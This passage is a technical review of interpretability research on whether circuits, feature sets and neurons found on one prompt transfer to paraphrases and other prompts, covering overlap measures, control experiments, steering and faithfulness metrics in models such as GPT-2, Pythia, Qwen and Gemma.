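In Pythia-1.4B, adding the edges produced a gain of 0.756 on their own condition and 0.733 outside it, so the transfer efficiency was 97%. Across the five models, efficiency ranged from 81% to 97%. But in each model, the gain on the edges' own condition (0.12, 0.30, 0.45, 0.51 and 0.76) equals the gap between the common core and the full circuit. This suggests that the researchers added every edge outside the core, including those that several bands share. If so, transfer efficiency mostly repeats information in the transfer matrix and is not separate evidence about band-specific edges.

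Another test patched the last-token residual stream from one prompt into another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts used the same band. The patch worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B. The model may already have computed the answer by then, so this is good evidence that the answer has the same format for all bands, but weaker evidence that the model computes it the same way.

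In all five models, circuits still had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own condition. This advantage disappeared when the researchers set removed edges to zero instead of patching them, but that change also reduced the three largest models to near chance, leaving little to measure. The results therefore don't rule out slight specialisation. The researchers also gave each edge a single score for all token positions, which may make transfer look better than it is.

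The researchers repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement with rarer and more common nouns. Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%, and the edges found in at least three of five conditions matched the accuracy of the full circuits almost exactly.

### A control with two real routes

To check that their test could detect a difference if one existed, the same researchers trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token determines which of two rules applies. Under one rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a word in the prompt and copy the word after it. Under the other, it must ignore the prompt and answer from a table it memorised during training.

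Seven of the models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the researchers checked whether the two rules used different components. In six models, ablating the attention heads above the first layer damaged copying but not memory, and ablating the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. The researchers then ran the same search and transfer tests on these six models.

Circuits for the same rule had an average edge overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Circuits of these sizes would overlap by about 0.14 by chance. Circuits kept 99.9% of their accuracy on new samples for the same rule but scored 58% on the other rule, where guessing between the two candidate answers would give 50%. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

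The overlap between repeated samples is the useful baseline, like a split-half ceiling. Changing the rule lowered overlap by 0.58 from that baseline, while changing the frequency band lowered it by at most 0.032.

The copying study is strong evidence that low overlap alone does not prove a different mechanism. However, it includes no case in which circuits still transferred when overlap was far below the level for repeated samples.

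### Keeping whole components inflates the score

A transfer test can also give the wrong answer if it keeps too much of the model. Suppose an attention head has 100 outgoing edges and the circuit includes three of them. An edge-level test keeps only those three, while a source-level test keeps all 100 because the head is in the circuit.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the choice between edge-level and source-level evaluation changed the accuracy of the common core by 22 to 85 percentage points. In Pythia-1.4B, the core's accuracy was about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level. An incomplete circuit can therefore look nearly perfect at source level, and a source-level transfer matrix could have high scores everywhere just because each circuit includes most of the important components.

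Feature graphs can have the same problem. A test that keeps the selected features with all their connections checks the list of features but not the edges the graph shows between them.

### Searching deliberately for different circuits

In the copying study, different circuits appeared as a by-product of resampling. Chen and colleagues looked for them on purpose. They used a method that learns which edges to keep and requires the circuit to work alone, with every other edge set to zero. After finding one circuit, R, they searched again with an added penalty,

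L_overlap = (1 / |E|) · Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R,

where |E| is the number of edges in the model and σ(lₑ) measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the search favours keeping edge e. The second search can reuse edges from the first circuit, but it pays for each one.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both gave the correct name every time. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, compared with about 1.9% expected by chance. On eight other sets of prompts, mostly about grammatical agreement, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%.

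These figures show that two successful circuits can differ this much, but they don't measure the typical difference. When the researchers changed only the random seed and left out the penalty, overlaps ranged from 18.5% to 26.4%, which is still low for circuits that describe the same model on the same task.

Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no single core mechanism, because when they repeated the search 20 times, only 11 edges were common to all the indirect-object circuits with the penalty, or 20 edges without it. But requiring an edge to appear in all 20 circuits is very strict. An edge with an independent 80% chance of appearing in each circuit would appear in all 20 only about 1% of the time. The 11 common edges also solved the task with over 90% accuracy on their own, so they look rather like a core mechanism.

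The researchers reduced this core to three edges that still reached 86.7%. The edges form a chain from the input through the first MLP block to one attention head and to the output. None of the edges controls which words the head attends to, so the circuit probably can't follow the sentence's structure. It may rely on the wrong name occurring twice in the prompt and the correct name once. A circuit that can solve a task alone may therefore leave out most of what the full model does.

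When Chen and colleagues banned these three edges, they could still find an accurate circuit for each name order separately, but not one for prompts with both orders. A circuit that has to work for two templates may therefore need edges that neither template needs by itself.

### Counting every possible circuit

In very small networks, researchers can check every possible circuit instead of searching for one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that computed it perfectly. They then explained each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid explanations each, or about 45,500 in total.

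The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. It fell when the researchers trained a network to compute more logic gates at once, but it stopped falling significantly after four gates.

These networks are much simpler than language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit only has to get four cases right to be perfect. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in larger models but argue that someone would have to show why. They also point out that several explanations can coexist if the aim is only to predict or control the model. For transfer between prompts, a circuit that predicts what the model does on a paraphrase is useful even if another circuit predicts it equally well.

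Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits in large models. They assume that each part of a circuit adds a fixed amount to the output on each prompt, so that a circuit's output is a sum. They then round the outputs to a grid with spacing δ. If a model has E removable parts and a circuit uses s of them, the number of possible circuits is "E choose s", while the number of grid cells is at most

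(⌈2sB / δ⌉ + 1)^D,

where B is the largest contribution of any part and D is the number of prompts times the number of outputs measured. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall in the same cell and give nearly the same outputs. If the cells are crowded enough, two of the circuits in one cell must also have little overlap. As long as their outputs stay within half the answer margin of the full model's, they give the same answers.

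The argument has two weaknesses. Two circuits that share a cell resemble each other, but the proof assumes rather than shows that they also resemble the full model. The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof treats each head and MLP block as one removable part, which gives GPT-2 small 12 × 13 = 156 parts and about 10⁴⁷ possible circuits. With 100 prompts and only three possible values for each, there are 5 × 10⁴⁷ cells. Counting individual edges would allow far more circuits, but each new prompt still multiplies the number of cells.

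This suggests that harder tests should rule out more of the alternatives, and one of Chen and colleagues' experiments supports that. They used another search method, Edge Pruning, on the indirect-object task. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.064 when circuits only had to choose the correct name, and 0.340 when they had to reproduce the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. Testing a circuit on varied wordings and on more than the top answer should therefore make it less arbitrary as well as more general.

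### Features that fall just below a cutoff

Feature graphs can also differ because some sparse autoencoders keep a fixed number of features at each token. The public ones for Pythia-70M score 32,768 features, keep the 16 with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. The feature ranked 17th can't appear in a graph, even if its score was very close to the 16th.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often small changes affect this selection by setting one feature at a time to zero and observing which features the next layer's autoencoder selected. Across five pairs of autoencoders, the selection changed in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in feature activations.

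These changes had much less effect on the model's answer. In a test on subject-verb agreement, the newly selected features accounted for only 8% of the change in the answer margin. The type of dictionary also matters. In two autoencoders that keep every feature with a positive score, features that crossed zero made up only 5% of the squared change, because feature activations in these autoencoders rise gradually from zero instead of jumping.

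Li then trained autoencoders with different random seeds on the same model and tried to rebuild one seed's graph using the other seed's features. With all of the second seed's features, the rebuilt graph captured 0.85 of the original, measured by the squared strength of its edges. With only the features selected for the second seed's graph, it captured 0.47. Restoring the tenth of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that drop, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. Much of what seemed to be missing from the second graph was therefore just below the cutoff.

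This experiment compares training seeds on the same text, so it doesn't measure how often a paraphrase pushes features across a cutoff. A paraphrase does change the activations that determine the scores, so it probably has the same effect to some extent. Checking whether a missing feature is active on the second prompt won't show whether it narrowly missed the cutoff, because a feature just below the cutoff has an activation of zero. The feature's score before selection shows how close it was to the cutoff.

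### Changing only the contrasting prompts

Circuits can also change when the prompts stay the same. The *CircuitSteer* method finds circuits of sparse autoencoder features and uses them to change a model's behaviour. It connects features in successive autoencoders if they are active on the same prompts and point in similar directions. It then keeps the connections that are more common on target prompts, such as toxic ones, than on a contrasting set. At each layer, it averages the directions of the remaining features to get a steering vector, which researchers add to or subtract from the model's activations.

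In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) tested how much the contrasting set matters in Gemma-2 2B. The table compares each new circuit with the original one. In the "reshuffled" row, the target prompts changed too.

| Behaviour | Contrasting prompts | Edge overlap | Similarity of steering vectors (cosine) | Reduction in the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Original | 1 | 1 | 0.167 |
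| Toxicity | Wikipedia text | 0.364 | 0.646 | 0.170 |
| Toxicity | General web text | 0.071 | 0.601 | 0.118 |
| Sycophancy | Original | 1 | 1 | 0.070 |
| Sycophancy | New prompts of the same kind | 0.200 | 0.446 | 0.014 |
| Sycophancy | Reshuffled | 0.224 | 0.767 | 0.073 |
| Sycophancy | Wikipedia text | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| Sycophancy | General web text | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.000 |

For toxicity, using web text as the contrasting text reduced edge overlap to 0.07, but the steering vector stayed fairly similar and kept about 70% of its effect. For sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's stated opinion), using unrelated text made the method useless. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute this to the sycophancy prompts being multiple-choice questions. When the contrasting text has a different format, the method can't separate features for sycophancy from features for the format.

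Two of the sycophancy rows have almost the same edge overlap, 0.200 and 0.224, but the effect in one is five times that in the other. The similarity of the steering vectors better predicted which circuit would still work. Averaging probably helps explain this, since different features can have similar directions and add up to nearly the same vector.

The experiment is limited evidence about mechanisms because these edges show only which features occur together, without measuring how much one influences another. Steering shows what features can do, but it doesn't establish what they normally do.

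### High overlap can mislead too

Overlap alone doesn't prove whether two circuits use the same mechanism or different ones. Even circuits with high overlap may work differently, because the parts they share can be general-purpose, as in Li and Subramani's circuits, or can include an attention head that responds to different signals, as in Franco and colleagues'.

The overlap between Chen and colleagues' deliberately different circuits depends heavily on whether it is measured in edges or components. The two indirect-object circuits shared 4.1% of their edges but 64.2% of their components. One circuit contained 67.7% of the model's components and the other 73.0%, so two random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 54%. On a code documentation task, the circuits shared 11% of their edges but 93% of their components, so someone who compared only the components would conclude that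 the circuits were nearly identical.

### Do different templates use different mechanisms?

Wu and colleagues infer from low overlap that different templates trigger different circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns against inferences of this kind, but it doesn't refute the claim about templates. Its copying study varied how common the words were rather than how the prompt was worded, and almost all of its prompts had the same structure. The paper also says that some structural differences may be real.

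The evidence for templates also differs from the copying study, where changing the frequency band barely lowered the overlap. The circuits for Wu and colleagues' two groups of templates share almost nothing, which looks more like the control with two real routes. Chen and colleagues' searches also suggest that overlap near zero is unusual without a deliberate penalty, although they used a different search method and task. GPT-2 small therefore probably uses partly different pathways for the two groups, but the overlap doesn't show whether those pathways carry out the same steps.

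A transfer matrix with templates as its conditions would help settle the matter. Researchers would find circuits on several samples of prompts from each template, then score every circuit on every template while keeping only the selected edges. On each template, they would compare a circuit from another template with a circuit from a fresh sample of the same template. If both score equally well, the low overlap probably comes from the search. If only the same-template circuit works, the circuits are specific to their templates.

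Because several circuits may each be sufficient, researchers should also test removing edges from the full model. Suppose some edges appear only in template A's circuits and others only in template B's. If both sets belong to one mechanism, removing either should harm answers on both templates about equally. If the mechanisms differ, removing each set should mainly harm answers on its own template. If removing either set alone has little effect but removing both does harm, the model has redundant pathways, and each search has found only one of them.

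## Applying features found on one prompt to other prompts

Comparing circuits found on different prompts requires a separate search for each prompt, and each search adds noise. Another test needs only one search. Researchers choose a set of features or neurons on one prompt, then intervene on the same set while the model answers other prompts. If the set has the same effect there, it can help to predict or change the model's behaviour beyond the original prompt. But a set can pass this test for reasons that have little to do with the question, so interpreting the result requires controls.

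### Goodfire's Lion King neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers can study a model's own neurons without first training a dictionary of features. One demonstration uses a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, which the model Qwen3-32B answers with "Scar". Yavuz (2026) writes in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* that Goodfire found a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons in an attribution graph and removed them. The model then answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

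This is good evidence that the group matters to the answer. But Yavuz points out that Goodfire's public account doesn't report how it chose the size of the group, how it removed the neurons or what removing smaller subsets would do. The result for one riddle also doesn't show whether the same neurons would matter if someone reworded it, or whether removing them would disrupt answers to unrelated riddles.

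Neurons would be more likely to transfer if each had only one function. Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

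Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that most neurons in a newer Qwen model have a single role within circuits, or one that far outweighs the rest, but that some have several, depending on the context. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second role related to tornadoes. A neuron's role on one prompt is therefore a reasonable guess about its role on another, but researchers still have to test that guess.

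### The frozen-set test

The test has six steps:

1. Choose the set on one prompt, using a rule fixed in advance.
2. Freeze the members of the set, the type and strength of the intervention, the token positions and the definition of success.
3. Write down what should happen on each test prompt if the explanation is right.
4. Apply the set to paraphrases, and then to neighbouring questions.
5. Measure how far the answer margin falls on each prompt, relative to its normal size there.
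6. Repeat the test with control interventions.

For the first step, Yavuz estimates how much the margin m would fall if a neuron with activation a went to zero:

a · ∂m/∂a.

A neuron with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.2 would get an estimate of 0.6 logits. The estimate assumes the margin changes linearly with the activation, so Yavuz also measures the true effect of the most promising neurons one at a time. The final set contains the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect, so that neurons that are weak on their own can be included.

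The predictions in the third step should include prompts on which suppressing the set should have no effect. If a set is supposed to represent Texas, suppressing it should affect "The governor of the state containing Houston is" but not the question about Oakland. Without a prediction of this kind, a researcher could describe any result as a success, calling a large effect on the Oakland question "generalisation" and a small one "specificity".

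Testing paraphrases first makes the results on neighbouring questions easier to interpret. If suppressing the Texas features has no effect on the Oakland question, the features may be specific to Texas, or they may matter only for the original wording of the Dallas question. A strong effect on paraphrases of that question rules out the second explanation.

For the fifth step, the relative effect is

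Δ/m₀ = (m₀ − m_S) / m₀,

where m₀ is the normal margin and m_S is the margin while the researcher intervenes on the set S. A value of 0 means no effect, 1 means that the two answers are tied, and anything above 1 means that the model now prefers the alternative. Dividing by the margin makes prompts with different margins easier to compare, but it also makes small effects look large when the model was nearly undecided. It is therefore best to report the change in logits as well, and to exclude prompts with very small margins, as Yavuz does for margins below 1.

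Freezing is simple for zero ablation, since zero is the same on every prompt. Patching also requires a choice of which values to insert. Suppose a researcher has found neurons that change the model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba" when set to their values on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" On a question about the Eiffel Tower, the researcher could reuse those values, which tests whether the same signal has the same effect. Or the researcher could take new values from "In which country is the Eiffel Tower?", which tests whether the same neurons have an equivalent effect for other content. A set of neurons could pass one test and fail the other, so researchers should report which one they used.

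The original prompt is a poor baseline for judging how much of a feature set's effect transfers to other prompts. Researchers choose the set for its large effect on that prompt, and part of that effect may come from quirks of the prompt. If so, the effect will tend to be smaller on any other prompt, even a close paraphrase. A second paraphrase that wasn't used to choose the set gives a better estimate of its usual effect.

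The controls rule out different explanations:

| Control | What the researcher does | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Intervenes in the same way on the same number of other units from the same layers | Any disturbance of this size would change the answer |
| Influence-matched | Intervenes on other units with the same total influence in the attribution graph | Any equally influential units would change the answer |
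| Content-matched | Keeps the chosen units but gives them values from other prompts of the same type | The units carry only what all such prompts have in common |

The random control is the most common and usually the easiest to beat, because most units have almost no effect on any particular answer. Yavuz used one random set per question. Several would be better, because they would show how much the result varies by chance.

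### Neurons that affect every question

Yavuz's first study shows how a set of neurons can pass most of these checks without representing anything about the question. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons from two layers according to how much zeroing them at the last token lowered the margin.

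Zeroing all 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Yavuz also ranked every possible subset of the 12 by its measured effect. The ranking was nearly the same on reworded questions, with Spearman correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. On ten new capital questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24%.

Yavuz then gave the neurons their values from other capital questions instead of setting them to zero, and the margin changed by about 1% or less. It made no difference whether the other question had the same correct letter or the opposite one, so the neurons don't seem to represent the city or the letter.

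This happened because the neurons' activations barely changed between questions. A neuron's activation was typically 2.53 and differed by only 0.12, or about 5%, from its average on the other questions. Zeroing the neurons removes a nearly constant signal that the model needs whichever capital the question is about. One neuron in layer 14 had the strongest effect on each of the ten questions, even when Yavuz swapped the two options.

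The random control couldn't have revealed this, because random neurons don't affect any of the questions, which makes the chosen neurons look special by comparison. Testing more capital questions wouldn't have revealed it either, since the neurons would have passed every time.

These 12 neurons therefore can't explain why the model chose Paris, even though they are part of how it answers. Yavuz intervened on neurons in only two layers and only at the last token, so the model may process the city elsewhere.

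### Neurons specific to one chain of facts

The second study used two-step questions, as in Goodfire's example. Arora and colleagues had already found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate state in questions like the one about Dallas, and steered them to change the model's output. Yavuz asked how many of the neurons in such a set are necessary and whether they work on other questions.

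Yavuz wrote 20 chains of facts, each leading from a subject through a "bridge" to an answer. In "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the bridge is Simba and the answer is Scar. In "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?", the bridge is France and the answer is Paris.

The models tested were Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They recalled nearly all the separate facts, but each answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions correctly in the first wording. A typical mistake was to give the bridge as the answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. Yavuz kept the 10 or 11 chains per model for which the model recalled both facts and answered the combined question with a margin of at least 1.

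For each chain, Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Yavuz then looked for 12 neurons whose activations, copied from that run into the combined question, most reduced the margin of the final answer ("Scar") over the bridge, which is the first step's answer ("Simba"). Patching all 12 made the model prefer the bridge in 28 of 32 cases across the three models, and in 26 of the 32 its generated text began with the bridge. Patching 12 random neurons never changed which answer the model preferred.

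The table compares the two studies. All numbers except the correlations are median effects relative to the margin. The ranges for the chains cover the three models.

| Test | Capital questions, neurons set to zero | Two-step chains, neurons patched |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.27 | 1.52 to 1.89 |
| 12 random neurons | 0.00 | No answer changed |
| Correlation between subset effects on original and reworded questions | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
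| Same neurons, other questions | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.18 |
| Same neurons with values from other questions | About 0 | 0.85 to 0.92 |

In both studies, the set outperformed random neurons when the wording changed, and its subsets kept their ranking. The neurons for capital questions also affected new questions almost as much as the original ones. The neurons for a chain had little effect on other chains, even though Yavuz patched in values from each chain's own first step. On the seven chains that all three models could answer, the effect on other chains was 0.01 to 0.03.

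The neurons Yavuz found transferred to rewordings but had only a weak effect on other chains. Together, the two results suggest that the neurons have something to do with the facts in the chain. Without the transfer to rewordings, the weak effect on other chains might only mean that the neurons matter in one sentence.

These results don't show that the neurons represent only the bridge. When Yavuz patched in values from the combined question of a different chain, the margin still fell by 0.85 to 0.92 of its normal size, about half the drop that the correct values caused. Part of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the original answer, whatever the new values represent. The confidence intervals are also wide, running from 0.02 to 1.40 for Qwen.

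The other chains also differ substantially from the Lion King question. For example, the questions about Beethoven's native language and the ocean next to Portugal share neither an entity nor a relation with it. A low median over all pairs could hide stronger transfer between similar chains, such as the Eiffel Tower and Pyramids questions, where each answer is the capital of the landmark's country. Reporting those pairs separately would be useful.

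### What the correlation on rewordings shows

A correlation of 0.98 compares the order of the effects, not their size, so it doesn't by itself show near-perfect transfer. The correlation would be 1 even if rewording the question halved the effect of every subset. Yavuz also describes the effects on rewordings as strong in size.

The calculation also includes 4,095 subsets of the same 12 neurons, which provide much less evidence than 4,095 independent measurements would. The neurons' effects roughly add up here, so the 12 individual effects determine nearly all the results. Larger subsets tend to have larger effects on both prompts, which raises the correlation even if different neurons matter on each prompt.

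Suppose six neurons each lower the margin by 3 logits on the original prompt, the other six each lower it by 1, and these effects are swapped on the paraphrase. The strongest neurons have become the weakest, but the correlation across all subsets is still about 0.6. Yavuz's figures are well above that, so the same neurons probably do matter most in both wordings. A correlation of 0.7 in another experiment would be much weaker evidence. Reporting each neuron's effect on each wording would show directly whether the same neurons matter most.

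### How many of the neurons matter

The full set of 12 neurons was rarely necessary. On the Lion King chain, the smallest subset that made the model prefer "Simba" had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. On some other chains, a single neuron was enough.

In many chains, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Among chains where the full set worked, this happened in 3 of 10 for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. Yavuz identified these subsets from the margin and didn't check what text the model would generate with each.

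Disjoint subsets were more common when the model's answer led by a small margin. They appeared in 13 of 15 chains with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing the Qwen results, so the pattern is only suggestive. It is plausible, though, because a small effect can change a nearly undecided answer, and more subsets can produce a small effect than a large one.

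In a transfer test, a frozen set can therefore still change the answer to a paraphrase even if some of its neurons no longer contribute. A claim that "the set transfers" may then be true of only four or five of the 12 neurons. Testing the neurons one at a time on the paraphrase takes little compute and shows which ones still contribute.

Yavuz tested models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, using at most 11 chains per model. The method favours neurons that have an effect by themselves, and it tests only the last token. Goodfire's example used a 32-billion-parameter model and a different group of neurons, so Yavuz's results neither confirm nor refute it.

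### Transfer can be too broad

Transfer usually supports an explanation, but it can also weaken one, as in the capital questions. If certain neurons are supposed to explain why the model answered "Paris", they shouldn't have the same effect on every other capital question. How widely an effect should transfer depends on the claim. Features for "capital" should matter for all capital questions, features for Texas only when Texas is relevant, and features for the two-option format whatever the question is about.

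A neuron that promotes a single word can also affect the answers to unrelated questions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" in answers to two unrelated questions, one about a program for cracking passwords (John the Ripper) and one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. If a researcher chose this neuron on the password question and then suppressed it on the Gospel question, the neuron would probably appear to transfer. That result would support the claim that the neuron promotes "John", but not that it recalls facts about software.

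Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Intervening on a small frozen set may therefore lower the margin on a paraphrase without changing the answer. This would look like a complete failure if we counted only changed answers, which is another reason to measure the margin.

A lack of transfer can also mislead, because zeroing a neuron that is barely active on the new prompt does almost nothing. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run of their model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Before concluding that a set of neurons has a different effect on a paraphrase, researchers should check whether those neurons are active on it. If they aren't, patching in their activations from the original prompt can show whether they would have the same effect.

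### Swapping one US state for another

Birardi and Paulo ran a much larger test of features from one prompt's graph on other prompts. For each of the 50 US states, they traced a question that asks for the capital of the state containing a named city. They tried to make Gemma-2 2B answer each question with every other state's capital. For example, to change the answer for Dallas to "Sacramento", they suppressed the features labelled for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and amplified the features from the Oakland graph labelled for Oakland, California and Sacramento.

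They let the model recompute its attention during the intervention, which makes the test harder to pass than one with frozen attention.

The intervention succeeded on 72.8% of the 2,450 pairs of states. A random set with the same number of features in each layer, but none whose labels were related to the question, succeeded on 0.7%. Birardi and Paulo also tested the features with the most influence in the graph, ignoring their labels and matching the total influence. These succeeded on 4.2%, so intervening on influential features isn't enough to produce the right capital.

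The labelled features did better than the random ones in three other domains as well, but by very different amounts:

| Question | Pairs | Labelled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

However, Birardi and Paulo adjusted the intervention for each pair, so these rates don't measure how often a fixed intervention works. They had seven options for which features to intervene on: the city, the state, the capital or any combination of these. If the default strength of 20 didn't work, they tried a range of others, found where the model's output began to change most sharply, and tried up to six more strengths there. A pair counted as a success if any of these attempts worked. The default combination of all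 three was the best choice for only 15% of pairs, and the other successes came from smaller combinations.

Taking the best result for each pair can make a method look much more general than it is. If each of the seven combinations works on a different 10% of pairs, the best-of-seven success rate is 70%, but a researcher who has to choose one combination in advance for new prompts should expect to succeed only 10% of the time.

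Birardi and Paulo allowed the same adjustments for random features, and even the best of three random sets almost never worked. This comparison is good evidence that the labelled features carry information about particular states. But the 72.8% figure shows how often some setting can produce the desired capital, not how often one fixed setting would.

A better test would choose the settings on some pairs and apply them to others. The results suggest this could work, because the best combination seems to depend mostly on the state whose capital the researchers want the model to produce. For California, one could choose the combination and strength using half of the other states, then measure success on the remaining half without changing either setting.

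Birardi and Paulo came closer to applying a single frozen set of features in one comparison, which used a Dallas graph already labelled by hand, with 21 features grouped into five supernodes. They amplified features from these groups in the questions for the other 49 states to make the model answer "Austin". This worked for 38 states, compared with 40 for the automatically labelled Dallas features and none for random features. The Dallas features stayed the same throughout, but the researchers counted a state as a success if any of the combinations worked.

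### Suppressing an answer and producing another

An intervention can change an answer by suppressing the original or by promoting a new one. Suppression is weaker evidence that the features are labeled correctly, because many kinds of damage to a model can make a correct answer less likely.

Suppose "Scar" has a logit of 14, "Simba" has 10 and every other name has 6 or less. Any intervention that lowers the logit of "Scar" by more than 4 makes the model answer "Simba", even if it doesn't raise the logit of "Simba". This could happen in two-step questions, since models often give the bridge entity by mistake even without an intervention.

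Lowering one logit by 5 changes the answer margin as much as raising the other by 5, so reporting the two logits separately, as Yavuz does, is more informative. Across the three models, patching lowered the correct answer by a median of 3.7 logits and raised the bridge by 4.1, so the new values did more than remove the old answer. Zeroing a separately chosen set lowered the correct answer by 5.4 and raised the bridge by 2.7. In Qwen, zeroing raised the bridge by only 0.5, so it mostly lowered the correct answer.

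A specific new answer is less likely to appear by accident. There are 49 wrong state capitals, and there is no particular reason that damaging the features for Austin would make the model output Sacramento instead of another one. The swaps also include a content-matched comparison, because each state's features have to produce that state's own capital, not just a different capital.

The choice of which features to amplify also matters. Amplifying a "say Sacramento" feature may simply force the word into the output, which is little evidence of how the model answers the question. Amplifying only the features for California is a better test, because the model still has to get from the state to its capital. By default, Birardi and Paulo intervene on the city, state and capital together, so an overall success rate doesn't measure how often the model completed that step itself. For a claim about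 two-step reasoning, the success rate with only the state features would be the most relevant figure.

An effect at 20 times a feature's normal activation is weak evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use. Choosing the intervention strength on the first prompt, using the same strength on the others, and keeping it close to values that occur naturally makes the result easier to interpret.

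### Addition features outside arithmetic

Features sometimes recur in contexts very different from the prompt where researchers found them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the circuit estimates the sum, and another computes its last digit. The second part includes features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promote answers ending in 5.

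The researchers then looked for other texts where these features were active. Some contained no explicit sum. In one, the model had to predict the year in a journal citation, which it could work out from the volume number and the year the journal began. Another was a table of astronomical observations, where adding a typical duration to the start time gives the end time.

If these features add final digits wherever that sum is needed, as claimed, they should have a broad effect. They should activate on a text that requires adding a 6 and a 9, even if it has no plus sign, but not on one that contains those digits without requiring their sum.

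To show that a feature does the same job in a citation, researchers have to change its activation and check whether the last digit of the predicted year changes as the arithmetic requires. Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the features in a few examples they studied closely, and the predictions changed as expected. The evidence is weaker for the many other texts that activate the features, since activation alone doesn't show that the model is using them to add.

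Even in the examples with interventions, only part of the explanation carries over. The features for adding final digits can transfer to the citation, but the rest of the computation is different. For the citation, the model first has to determine that addition is useful and retrieve the year the journal began, and it doesn't need to do either for 36 + 59.

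## Changes of prompt structure and context that break a circuit

A circuit can work on every rewording a researcher tries and still fail when someone adds a sentence, puts an adverb before the verb, or asks the question late in a long conversation. These failures help show which parts of an explanation hold only for the original prompts. But a bad score on a new prompt doesn't always mean the circuit has failed.

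### Circuit failures, model failures and small margins

The table gives invented answer margins for four prompts. Faithfulness here is simply the circuit's margin divided by the full model's.

| Prompt | Full model's margin | Circuit's margin | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Adverb added | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Misleading name added | −2 | −1.8 | 0.9 |
| Ambiguous wording | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |

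The adverb breaks the circuit, because the full model still answers confidently and the circuit doesn't. The misleading name makes the model answer wrongly, and the circuit reproduces the mistake, so the explanation succeeds even though the answer is incorrect. The ratio looks worst for the ambiguous wording, but the circuit is only 0.5 logits away from the model, the same distance as on the original prompt.

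Extreme ratios of this kind do occur. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu and colleagues measured unfaithfulness, the distance of the faithfulness score from 1. For one subject-verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges and rose to about 80 when they allowed more edges. Scores this bad usually came from prompts where the model's preference barely differed from its preference on the contrasting prompt, which makes the denominator of the faithfulness score nearly zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts than on others.

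Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the circuit's total effect over all prompts by the model's total effect, instead of averaging each prompt's ratio. For the original and ambiguous prompts in the table, the average ratio is 3.45, while the ratio of the totals is 5.1 / 5.1 = 1. The second score is perfect only because the errors on the two prompts cancel out, so it helps to report the absolute gap for each prompt as well.

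### Structure that contradicts the described algorithm

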